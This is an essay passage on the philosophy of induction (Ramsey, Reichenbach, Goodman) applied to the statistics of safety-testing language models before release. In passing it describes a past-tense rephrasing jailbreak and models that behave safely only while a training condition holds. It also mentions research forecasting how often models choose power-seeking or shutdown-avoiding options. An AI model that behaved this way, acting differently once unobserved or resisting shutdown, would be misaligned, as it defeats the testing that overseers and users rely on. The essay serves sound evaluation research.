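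Ramsey also limited what induction has to achieve. We can ask how probable past experience makes tomorrow's sunrise without asking how probable it makes a sunrise every morning forever. Everyone is more confident that the sun will rise tomorrow than that a single throw of two dice won't come up double six, so their degree of belief in the sunrise is above 35/36. Ramsey thought that if induction ever needs a justification, it is for expectations like this one. In 1929 he compared beliefs to a map we steer by, and remarked that our journey is over before we need its remoter parts. A developer likewise needs a prediction only about the conversations a model will actually have, which may number 10 million but are finite.

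### Reliable habits and lucky ones

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. In *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, Weng Hong Tang argues that Ramsey held an early version of this view decades before the philosophers usually associated with it, and that he applied it first to degrees of belief. Ramsey extended the approach in his note "Knowledge" (1929), where he wrote that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain, and obtained by a reliable process. Tang explains that by "certain" Ramsey meant certain enough for practical purposes.

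On Tang's reading, the habit has to be reliable, but the person who has it need not know that it is. Tang points out that Ramsey did not mention a requirement that beliefs match known frequencies in either the toadstool or the memory example, though some readers attribute one to him. This matters a lot for answering Hume, because people could never reasonably begin to use induction if they first had to know that it was reliable. If its being reliable is enough, they can use it reasonably without having settled that question.

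But a developer who asks others to accept a prediction cannot stop there. Ramsey wrote that we say "I know" without thinking about reliability, but that if we did think about it, we would remain certain only if we thought our way of forming the belief was reliable. A regulator deciding whether to rely on a company's tests has to consider reliability from the start.

Matching the right proportion is not enough for a good forecast either. Tang describes a forecaster who knows that it rains in Bali on 70% of days and announces a 70% chance of rain every morning, whatever the sky looks like. Her forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as she predicts, but they are not much use. Similarly, if 95% of released models had behaved acceptably, a company could announce 95% confidence in each new one without running any tests. Tang would require a person's confidence to match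 the proportion of true beliefs given all their evidence, so the forecaster would have to take dark clouds into account. He thinks Ramsey's account, which ties confidence in a memory to how strong the memory feels, can be extended this way.

A habit can also be right by luck. Suppose someone guesses wildly that a toadstool is poisonous because it is yellow, and all yellow toadstools happen to be poisonous. The habit never fails, but the belief hardly seems reasonable. Tang finds a possible answer in Ramsey's 1928 notes, which is to assess the wider habit that produced the narrow one. Here the wider habit is guessing the properties of things from their colours, and such guesses will usually be wrong.

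### The circle and the counter-inductivist

Ramsey wrote that trusting induction is reasonable because, in our world, inductive arguments lead on the whole to true opinions. The evidence for that is itself inductive, so his reasoning was circular in the way Hume described.

Ramsey accepted that we have to use induction to judge whether induction is reliable, but he denied that this circle is vicious. To ask for a proof that induction is trustworthy, he said, "is to cry for the moon". He compared induction with memory. We can find out how accurate memory is only by using it, because an experiment on memory is useless unless we remember the result. Nobody can prove that the world did not begin two minutes ago with all our memories in place, and philosophers do not usually treat the lack of a proof as a scandal.

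The comparison between memory and induction is good up to a point. People have relied on memory in general to learn that particular kinds of memory are poor, so many of them now write down telephone numbers. They could have found that those kinds of memory were reliable, so the investigation was informative even though it used memory. We can use induction in the same way to find out whether a particular method of prediction works. Neither investigation would reassure someone who doubted memory or induction altogether.

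A counter-inductivist expects the opposite of what has happened so far. After 99 poisonous yellow toadstools, he expects the next one to be safe to eat. If we point out that his method has nearly always failed, he can reply that this is an excellent reason to expect it to succeed next time. His method supports itself just as induction does, so self-support alone does not make a habit reasonable.

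Ramsey's position survives this because he did not base his case for induction on inductive evidence that induction works. He conceded that we cannot prove to a man without the habit of induction that he is wrong. Such a man violates neither formal logic nor the laws of probability, but he lacks a very useful habit and is therefore much less likely to have true opinions. Whether he or the rest of us will usually be right is a matter of fact. We rely on induction to judge that fact, so the argument will not satisfy a thoroughgoing sceptic, which Ramsey had not promised to do.

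### Keynes's complaint

Keynes was not satisfied either. *Keynes on Ramsey on Probability* (2014) reproduces a passage from his biographical essay on Ramsey. In it, he yielded to Ramsey on the nature of probability, agreeing that the basis of our degrees of belief is part of our human equipment, like perception and memory, and perhaps given to us by natural selection. But he thought that Ramsey had not quite distinguished rational belief from belief in general, and that calling induction a useful mental habit was "not getting to the bottom" of it. According to Gerrard, scholars still disagree about how far Keynes accepted Ramsey's views.

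Tang shows that when Ramsey called induction useful, he meant that it leads to true beliefs. The complaint would be decisive if he had meant that it was comforting or profitable, since false beliefs can be both. In an unfinished book, Ramsey discussed a man who avoids certain acts because he believes they would send him to hell. This belief is useful in Ramsey's sense only if it really saves him from hell. It might also keep him out of prison, but that would have no bearing on whether it was true.

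Keynes could still ask why it does, and Ramsey agreed that the question was worth asking. He said that philosophy can analyse induction, determine how useful it is, and find out which characteristics of nature it depends on. The limited variety that Keynes wanted as a premise might be one of those characteristics. But Ramsey thought that we would discover this by induction, and that people could reasonably expect bread to nourish them before anyone had discovered it.

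Keynes was right that such an explanation would be valuable. A habit that has worked so far for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. If we knew what its success depended on, we could check whether those conditions still held.

### Reichenbach's best bet

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach wanted more than Ramsey offered. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, he wrote that calling induction a habit does not justify it, and that we have to show it is a *good* habit. He thought he could do so without assuming that nature is uniform.

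Reichenbach compared induction to operating on a patient with a grave disease. The doctor does not know whether an operation will save the patient, but does know that nothing else could, so it is reasonable to operate. Reichenbach argued that induction is reasonable for the same reason, except that his argument, unlike the doctor's, does not rely on past experience.

The argument depends on the idea of a limit. Suppose that a series of tests goes on forever, and that we record the proportion of failures after each one. The proportion has a limit if there is a fixed value such that, for any margin we choose, however small, the proportion eventually stays within that margin of the value. Reichenbach thought the aim of induction was to find such limits. His rule is to assume that the limit equals the proportion observed so far, and to correct this as new results come in. Nobody knows whether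 a limit exists, but if one does, the rule will by definition eventually come as close to it as we like, and if none does, no method can find one.

The proof is valid, but it works equally well for infinitely many other rules. One such rule adds 1,500 divided by the number of tests to the observed failure rate, up to a maximum of 100%. After 3,000 clean tests, Reichenbach's rule gives a failure rate of zero and the second rule gives 50%. After 3 million clean tests, the second rule gives 0.05%. The added amount shrinks towards zero, so both rules reach the same limit. By changing the number 1,500, we can get any failure rate we like after 3,000 clean tests from a rule that is still certain to be right in the end.

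Reichenbach acknowledged that rules with such a correction exist. He replied that his own carries the smallest risk, and that the choice matters little because all of them reach the same value if we continue for long enough. But his argument gives no bound on how long that takes, and the company has to decide now, with 3,000 results. It will also have only 10 million future conversations, and the first 10 million cases in an infinite series can have any failure rate without affecting the limit.

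Ramsey can give a reason to reject the rule that predicts 50%. People who followed it would be wrong far more often, in the cases they actually meet, than people who followed the observed rate. His reason relies on facts about the world that we know only by induction. Reichenbach wanted to avoid relying on such facts, but without them he has no guarantee about any prediction that somebody could use.

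### Laws as rules for judging

In "General Propositions and Causality" (1929), Ramsey applied the idea of habit to general statements. He thought that believing all men are mortal consists partly of saying so, and partly of being ready to believe of any man we meet that he will die. He rejected the view that "All men are mortal" is a long list of claims, one for each man, because nobody could write out the list and it would go beyond anything we know or need. He called such statements "not judgments but rules for judging". A person can reject a rule by declining to adopt it, without asserting its opposite.

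The difference matters when a developer reports that a model refuses requests for help with making poisons. The statement may be true beyond question as a summary of the test results, but treating it as a rule means expecting the model to refuse the next such request too. Ramsey called his view a forecasting theory because he thought a law is an attitude of expectation towards the future as well as a summary of known facts.

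Ramsey also considered how a community could go wrong without believing anything false. Suppose people had always assumed, for no reason, that strawberries would give them a stomach-ache, and so had never eaten any. Nothing they experienced would have contradicted that assumption. They did not experiment because they thought they already knew what would happen, and Ramsey said that not experimenting was their mistake. Similarly, a developer who never tries a model with a web browser will not find out if its rule fails there.

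Braithwaite had thought Ramsey was a pragmatist only about induction. According to Gerrard, Braithwaite recalled in 1982 that he was very surprised when he went through Ramsey's papers and found that the pragmatism extended well beyond induction.

Some of Ramsey's thinking seems to have reached Wittgenstein, who returned to Cambridge in early 1929 and talked often with Ramsey in the last year of Ramsey's life. Misak (2016), in *The Subterranean Influence of Pragmatism on the Vienna Circle*, traces the influence of the American philosopher Charles Peirce on Ramsey, and through Ramsey on Wittgenstein. Her most striking evidence is a notebook entry from the day after Ramsey died. In it, Wittgenstein wrote that to say there is a chair over there is to have a series of expectations, for example that one could walk over and sit on it. He added that this shows how people arrive at the pragmatist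 idea that a sentence is true as long as it proves useful. In lectures over the next two years, he described hypotheses as rules for constructing statements about the future.

The timing and the similarity to Ramsey's "rules for judging" make Misak's case strong, and Wittgenstein credited Ramsey's criticism in the preface to the *Investigations* with helping him see his early mistakes. But Wittgenstein did not adopt all of Ramsey's view. Misak says that he wavered for the rest of his life over whether a hypothesis can be true, and that he disliked Ramsey's outlook enough to call Ramsey a materialist.

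The two men reached similar views on induction, but Ramsey can more easily explain what was wrong with bloodletting. On his account, inferring from one patient's recovery that the next would also recover was a bad habit, even when every physician shared it, because it seldom led to the truth.

### Which habit should we count?

Ramsey's account requires us to count how often a habit leads to truth, so we need to know which cases to include. Philosophers call these cases the reference class. The man who sees a yellow toadstool is also looking at a toadstool, a fungus under a birch tree, and something yellow. The proportion of unwholesome things may differ between these classes, so the degree of belief he should have may depend on which class we use.

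Ramsey answered in 1926 that the rule a person follows determines the class, so if the man reasons from "yellow toadstool", we count yellow toadstools. This also explains Norton's contrast between bismuth and wax. The bismuth inference belongs to a habit of generalising about chemical elements, which is usually right, and the wax inference belongs to a habit of generalising about mixtures, which is often wrong.

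By 1928 Ramsey had found difficulties with judging a habit by how often it leads to true beliefs. A person can sensibly form a bad habit from misleading experience. Someone who has eaten 20 yellow toadstools without harm may have been lucky, and then we do better to look at the wider habit of learning from 20 cases. A habit may also have few actual instances. Ramsey mentioned a card game that people play so rarely that a certain combination of cards has hardly ever come up. We then have in mind the chance that our theory of the game gives to the combination. That seems right for cards, but the theory itself comes from induction, and Ramsey noted that induction as a whole has no chance of this kind.

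He also gave an example in which two classes conflict. The death rate for men of 60 is one in ten, but all 20 red-haired men of 60 he has known lived to 70. Ramsey said that to decide what to expect of the next red-haired man of 60, he could only put the evidence before himself and let it act on his mind, because neither expectation is the really reasonable one.

If one in ten men die over the whole decade, 20 red-haired men would all survive about 12% of the time by luck alone, so the record is only weak evidence that red hair makes a difference. To judge how likely it was, before we met any of the 20, that red hair would matter, we need some knowledge of hair and health. No formula picks out the correct reference class, and Ramsey eventually suggested that we stop asking what is "reasonable" and ask what *usually* happens, which makes the vagueness explicit.

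In the 1928 notes, Ramsey also distinguishes biased from random selection. Before we generalize from the things we have seen to all things of that kind, we should consider whether being visible makes them special. In Tang's extreme example, most yellow toadstools are unwholesome, but the unwholesome ones are invisible, so people see only wholesome ones. Someone whose confidence matched the proportion among all yellow toadstools would be wrong about nearly every one they met. The cases that matter are those in which a person will actually use the habit.

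A company that trusts its 3,000 clean conversations is following several habits at once. One is trusting random samples, which has worked in many fields, though most of them have little to do with chatbots. Another is trusting safety tests of language models, which has a much shorter history. A third is trusting its own testers, who may have made such a prediction only a few times. Broader habits have more past cases to count, but those cases resemble this one less. Ramsey's account does not settle which habit to use, but it requires the company to say which one it is relying on and to look for that habit's results.

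Ramsey would therefore ask the developer how often people have been right when they followed the habit of concluding, from test results like these, that a model would behave acceptably after release.

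## How much can a clean test record show if the tests are a fair sample?

Ramsey judged a habit of inference by how often it leads to truth. A company that generalizes from randomly drawn tests can calculate that frequency without having to observe it, because probability theory gives the proportion of such samples that will mislead it.

Suppose that the company's 3,000 conversations are representative and independent of each other, that it releases the model it tested, and that the model does not react to being tested. The number of tests then mainly determines what the company can conclude.

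### The rule of three

If a model fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent, randomly chosen conversations are all free of failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a model that fails in 1% of conversations, this chance is 37% for 100 conversations and 5% for 299.

To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the rate at which the record had only a 5% chance of coming out clean:

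(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 3,000 clean conversations, the rule gives 3/3,000, so the company can say with 95% confidence that its model fails less than once in 1,000 conversations. A rate just below that would still produce nearly 10,000 serious failures in 10 million conversations.

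| True failure rate | Expected failures in 10 million conversations | Chance that 3,000 tests are all clean | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence that the rate is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | almost 0 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 5% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 74% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 97% | 299,572 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 99.97% | about 30 million |

To lower the bound to 1 in 10 million, the company would need three times as many clean tests as expected conversations. Even then, a model with exactly that failure rate would have a 63% chance of failing at least once after release.

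*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. Suppose a laboratory runs 3,000 tests on each of 1,000 models, of which 990 fail once in 1,000 conversations and 10 never fail. All 10 flawless models and about 49 of the others will get clean records. The tests expose 95% of the bad models, yet anyone who concludes from a clean record that a model is good will be wrong about 83% of the time. Ramsey would treat testing models and trusting clean records as two habits, the first judged across bad models and the second across clean records.

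The bound also assumes that the 3,000 conversations are independent. Kaur points out that many benchmarks contain families of prompts built from one template, which a model tends to pass or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. If the company's conversations came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to only about 880 independent ones, and the bound would rise to roughly 1 in 300. If a checker noticed only half of the failures, the bound would double.

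Developers do not always report what they counted. Kaur cites the document Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the document does not give the number of bad responses among the 1,640. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is what matters for deployment, and nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

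### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace, an eighteenth-century mathematician, asked how probable it is that the next trial will turn out like all the earlier ones. An answer requires a prior, which is a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates before any tests. Laplace used a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all these rates, the chance of *n* clean conversations is the integral of (1 − p)ⁿ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + 1 clean conversations is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next conversation is clean after *n* clean ones:

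(n + 1)/(n + 2)

Carnap's weights follow the same rule, so after three clean tests they gave a probability of 4/5 that the next test would be clean. After 3,000 clean conversations, the rule gives a probability of 1/3,002 that the next one will fail.

The same division gives the chance that the next *m* conversations are all clean, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the next 3,001 conversations, the chance is exactly one half. For the next 10 million, it is 3,001/10,003,001, or about 0.03%. The company can therefore be almost sure that the next conversation will go well while being almost sure that at least one of the next 10 million will go badly. Ramsey made the same distinction between expecting the sun to rise tomorrow and expecting it to rise every morning for evermore.

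*The Next Swan*, an essay on LessWrong, bases an argument on Ramsey's distinction, though it acknowledges that he never put the argument in this form. A person can bet that the next swan will be white, but could never collect on a bet that all swans are white. A bet that all 10 million of the company's conversations will be clean can be settled, but on Laplace's figures it is a very bad bet.

Both figures depend on the prior. The uniform prior implies an even chance, before testing, that the model fails in more than half of its conversations, which nobody would believe of a chatbot nearly ready for release. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 1. Under this prior, the next conversation has a 1 in 6,002 chance of failing, and the next 10 million have a 1.7% chance of all being clean. Switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior halves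 the first figure but multiplies the second by nearly 60.

Allowing even a small chance that the model is perfect makes a much bigger difference. Suppose the company gives a 10% chance to the model's having no faults at all and spreads the other 90% evenly over the possible failure rates. After 3,000 clean conversations, the chance that the next 10 million are all clean is 99.7% instead of 0.03%. The jump happens because the even spread places nearly all of the company's doubt on failure rates high enough for 3,000 tests to expose, so a clean record removes nearly all of that doubt.

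### How far a clean record should change an opinion

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a test result is as evidence, whatever the prior. It is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds of danger by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

Kaur calculates the ratio for a clean record on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Suppose a model fails at a rate of either 0.001 or 0.0005. The probability of a clean record is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower, so the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. A clean record on the company's 3,000 conversations would instead lower it from 50% to 18%. Even the smaller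 test is informative when harm is more common. If the two rates were 0.01 and 0.005, 520 clean prompts would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 7%.

Turning the calculation round shows which failure rates a developer can test for. To get a ratio of *τ* or lower, a developer needs about

n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

clean tests, where *p* is the higher rate and *r* is the lower rate as a fraction of it. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent tests and asks when a clean record could at least halve the odds that the rate is *p* rather than half of *p*. The answer is that *p* must be above about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms rarer than that, Kaur argues, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on evidence of other kinds.

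This boundary is less fixed than Kaur's word for it, "impossibility", suggests. A company that could run and check 10 million tests would move it to about 1 in 7 million. The boundary also depends on how much evidence the decision requires. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs a ratio of 0.01, which takes 9,204 clean tests if the higher rate is 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

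A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence than a larger sample. Suppose that a team of attackers would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. One unsuccessful campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Kaur calculates that a developer would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure to match it, if the dangerous model fails at a rate of 0.001 per prompt and the acceptable one at 0.0005. The attackers' success rates are invented, and to learn the real ones, a developer has to try the attack on a model known to be dangerous and on an acceptable one. The developer needs both rates because an unsuccessful attack provides no evidence if the attackers succeed equally often against both models, however high that rate is.

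### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced these limits long before they began testing chatbots. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that the most frequently quoted requirement for critical systems in civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

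Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for someone with no prior opinion about a system, any period without a failure gives an even chance that the system will run for at least as long again before it fails. Testers would therefore have to watch a system run for a billion hours without a failure to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting another billion.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

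Correcting each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement shortens the wait less than some engineers had hoped, because the most frequent faults appear first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and correcting it improves the system less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total running time rose nearly twelvefold. They also mention data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in one experimental program and found that 23 faults would have to be removed before it met the airliner standard, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

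Butler and Finelli assumed that a test takes as long as real use, but they noted that long testing times are not a problem for a slow system that testers can exercise quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. Language models are also easier to test in this respect, because a company can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. Running 30 million of them would cost a lot of money but would not take centuries. A person or another model would still have to judge every reply, and Butler and Finelli warned that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

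These results limit what testers can demonstrate, but very reliable systems may still be possible. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew the switches were this reliable from operating very many of them, not from tests before installation. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that without such a history, anyone who wants assurance of very high reliability must start with strong prior beliefs that have a scientific basis. Someone who needs to expect a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially hold that expectation before testing starts.

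### Conservative Bayesian inference

A developer may have reasons for confidence besides tests, such as a careful development process. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, describes a theory of certification that uses confidence that software has no faults to make a cautious prediction that it will run without failure. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) includes this calculation in the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

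The calculation needs a prior, and the 99.7% figure shows how much harm a convenient one can do. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who has to state a complete prior may well add assumptions that nobody has justified, and that when tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on them. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids them as follows:

1. The assessor states only the beliefs that they can defend, for example 90% confidence that the system has no fault.
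2. Infinitely many priors agree with those beliefs. They differ in where they put the remaining 10%.
3. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, turns each prior into a probability that future use will be free of failures.
4. The assessor reports the lowest of these probabilities.

When the only stated belief is confidence in having no fault, the worst prior puts all of the remaining doubt on a single failure rate. This rate is low enough for the tests to have missed it but high enough to cause trouble later. For the company, with 3,000 clean conversations behind it, the method gives these results:

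| Confidence before testing that the model has no fault | Worst-case chance that the next 3,000 are clean | Next 30,000 | Next 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 16% | 10% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 90% |

A clean record on 3,000 tests helps a lot in predicting the next 3,000 conversations but adds almost nothing for the next 10 million. Over 10 million conversations, the worst prior is one that puts the doubt on a failure rate of about 1 in a million, which 3,000 tests would almost never reveal. With that prior, a company that began 10% confident that its system never fails would still be about 10% confident after the tests. If it had spread its doubt evenly over all possible failure rates, it would be 99.7% confident.

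An assessment is conservative only with respect to a particular claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst prior for claims about future failure-free use, and they stress that a different claim, such as a ceiling on the failure rate, has a different worst prior. The results also assume that the tests are independent, and they cite earlier work showing that even small departures from independence can change the results significantly.

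A bigger obstacle for language models is the idea that a system might have no faults. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) limit this idea to systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect", and a chatbot is far from that simple. A single failure in testing would also disprove perfection, leaving the assessor with no other stated belief to rely on. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) address this for self-driving cars, which do crash occasionally. Their assessor states a degree of confidence that the failure rate is below some engineering target, and the method allows for a few failures. If the chatbot company were 90% confident that its model fails no more than once in a billion conversations, the worst-case chance of 10 million clean ones would be about 89%.

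The result is then only as reliable as the 90% figure. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest estimating such a figure from the fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that turned out to be as good as their developers believed. Littlewood and Strigini had already considered this approach and found that it leads back to Laplace's rule. If a development method has succeeded in all 10 earlier uses, an observer with no other information should give the next use an 11/12 probability of success. They also pointed out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are. This is Ramsey's problem of the reference class, and it is at least as hard for language models, because a new model may differ from its predecessors in ways its developer does not fully understand.

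### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A clean record shows only that the model did not fail each test. A developer can learn more by giving the model the same query many times, because its replies vary. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the proportion of replies that show the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get a harmless reply at the first attempt, even if one would get a harmful reply once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion.

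Most of the risk after release comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse queries than any in the test set. To estimate how much worse these will be, Jones and colleagues take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such queries are. If the extreme end of the distribution has a shape called a Gumbel tail, the points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries too rare to be in the test set. For example, a developer with 1,000 test queries can estimate how bad the worst query in 100,000 will be.

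In the main experiment, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the true value, which is the more dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries. But the average error across the main experiment was about 50-fold, so some misses were very large.

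Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computing power to calculate than the probability that the model gives any useful instructions. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. They also forecast how often a model would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of 5 percentage points for the worst case. That test used multiple-choice questions, and the researchers caution that a model may act differently in open-ended situations.

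The method needs fewer tests than the rule of three because it assumes that the line stays straight beyond the last observed point. Suppose that one user in 100,000 types a phrase that always makes the model fail, and that the model is otherwise harmless. The company's 3,000 conversations would very probably not include the phrase, so the ten highest elicitation probabilities would not reflect it and the forecast would be far too low. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, which fails if attackers adapt to the model. They checked forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test set, while the company needs a forecast for a deployment more than 3,000 times the size of its test set.

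Later researchers have tried to measure rare failures directly, with fewer samples than the rule of three would require. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a form of importance sampling in which researchers alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful replies more often, then sample from that version. They weight each reply by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 clean replies from the original model would only have shown that the probability was below about 1 in 170. The estimate is for one query at a time, so a developer still needs to know which queries users will send.

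Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in 10 produces a long reply, one in 10 long replies is very long, and one in 10 very long replies is extremely long, then one prompt in 1,000 produces an extremely long reply. At each stage, the method searches near the prompts that have already produced the longest replies, so it tests few ordinary prompts. It needed as few as 200 tests to estimate how often models produce extreme amounts of text. But a mathematical procedure selects the prompts, which are strings of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Eshra and colleagues therefore say their probabilities are suitable for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour will occur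 in deployment.

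## What if deployment differs from the tests?

The company used the rule of three to put a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 on its model's failure rate. That ceiling holds only for the model that was tested, and only for conversations drawn from the same mix as the 3,000 in the test. A month after release, users may be asking for different things, and the company may have retrained the model or given it a web browser. Only some of these changes will affect the failure rate, and the company can't tell which from the test results. The philosopher Nelson Goodman explained why with a puzzle about emeralds.

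### Goodman's "grue"

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman defined the word "grue" using a future time *t*. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*.

Every emerald examined so far is green and, because it was examined before *t*, also grue. So each piece of evidence for "All emeralds are green" has a matching piece of evidence for "All emeralds are grue". But the two generalisations differ about emeralds first examined after *t*, which are green if the first is true and blue if the second is. No emerald has to change colour for the second to be true.

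Goodman expected emeralds to stay green, but he wanted to know what makes the first generalisation better than the second, since both have the same form and the same number of confirming instances. Hume had asked why we expect regularities to continue. Goodman added that any set of observations fits countless regularities, which cannot all continue because they contradict each other.

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since which words need a time in their definitions depends on which words we start with. He defined "bleen", which applies to things examined before *t* that are blue, and to all other things that are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen".

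Goodman's own solution was to prefer "entrenched" words, meaning those that people have often used to make predictions. "Green" has a long history of such use, unlike "grue". This describes our practice well, but it doesn't explain why a word's history should make it a better guide to unseen emeralds. It also helps little with language models, because people have been making predictions about them for only a few years.

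### Safe or "saferous"

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version of the puzzle for AI safety. In their version, *E* is any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding in deployment, and "saferous" means safe while *E* holds and dangerous otherwise. A developer who trains a model on safe responses is also training it on saferous ones, because the two are the same during training. They add that most jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) can be seen as making some such condition false. For example, when people get a harmful answer by putting a request into the past tense, *E* might be that harmful requests are in the present tense.

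The puzzle applies to testing as well. If *E* holds in all the company's tests, a safe model and a saferous one would produce the same clean record, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1. Someone who thought "safe" 99 times as probable as "saferous" before the tests should still think so after 3,000 clean conversations, or 3 million. The tests are good evidence against other hypotheses, such as that the model fails once in 100 conversations, but they are no evidence about whether it is safe or saferous. A single test in which *E* was false could provide that evidence.

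A developer should therefore vary the conditions of the tests, but cannot vary all of them. Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that the number of tests needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks can differ. If conversations can differ in only ten ways, with two possibilities for each, there are 1,024 combinations, and running 3,000 tests on each would take more than 3 million conversations. The developer also cannot change some conditions, such as the fact that all the tests take place before release. Testers have to choose which conditions to vary, so they need some idea of which ones could matter before they begin.

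### Preferring what we could have guessed

Ebtekar and colleagues use a small example to show that we cannot get this idea from data alone. Suppose an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. We observe that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, and we want to predict what it does to 0.

About 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations. They divide equally among the 19 possible answers, with about 15 quintillion rules for each. This is the calculation from the *Tractatus* again, with 19 outcomes instead of two. Most people would guess 0, because the rule "leave the number as it is" fits. But so does the rule

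x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

if we start again from 0 after reaching 18, and this rule turns 0 into 9. Experience with earlier puzzles doesn't help unless we assume that the next puzzle will resemble them, and the same counting argument applies to that assumption.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose that we favour accessible hypotheses, meaning those that a short computer program could specify using information we already have. We could have guessed "leave the number as it is" after the first observation, but the other rule's formula contains all three observations, so we could not have picked it out before seeing them all.

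Ebtekar and colleagues also prove a theorem about an ideal predictor that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. By a standard scoring method, another predictor can do substantially better only if it already contains information about the answers. No computer could run the ideal predictor in full. The theorem also compares it only with other predictors, and they accept that we cannot be sure its predictions will be accurate.

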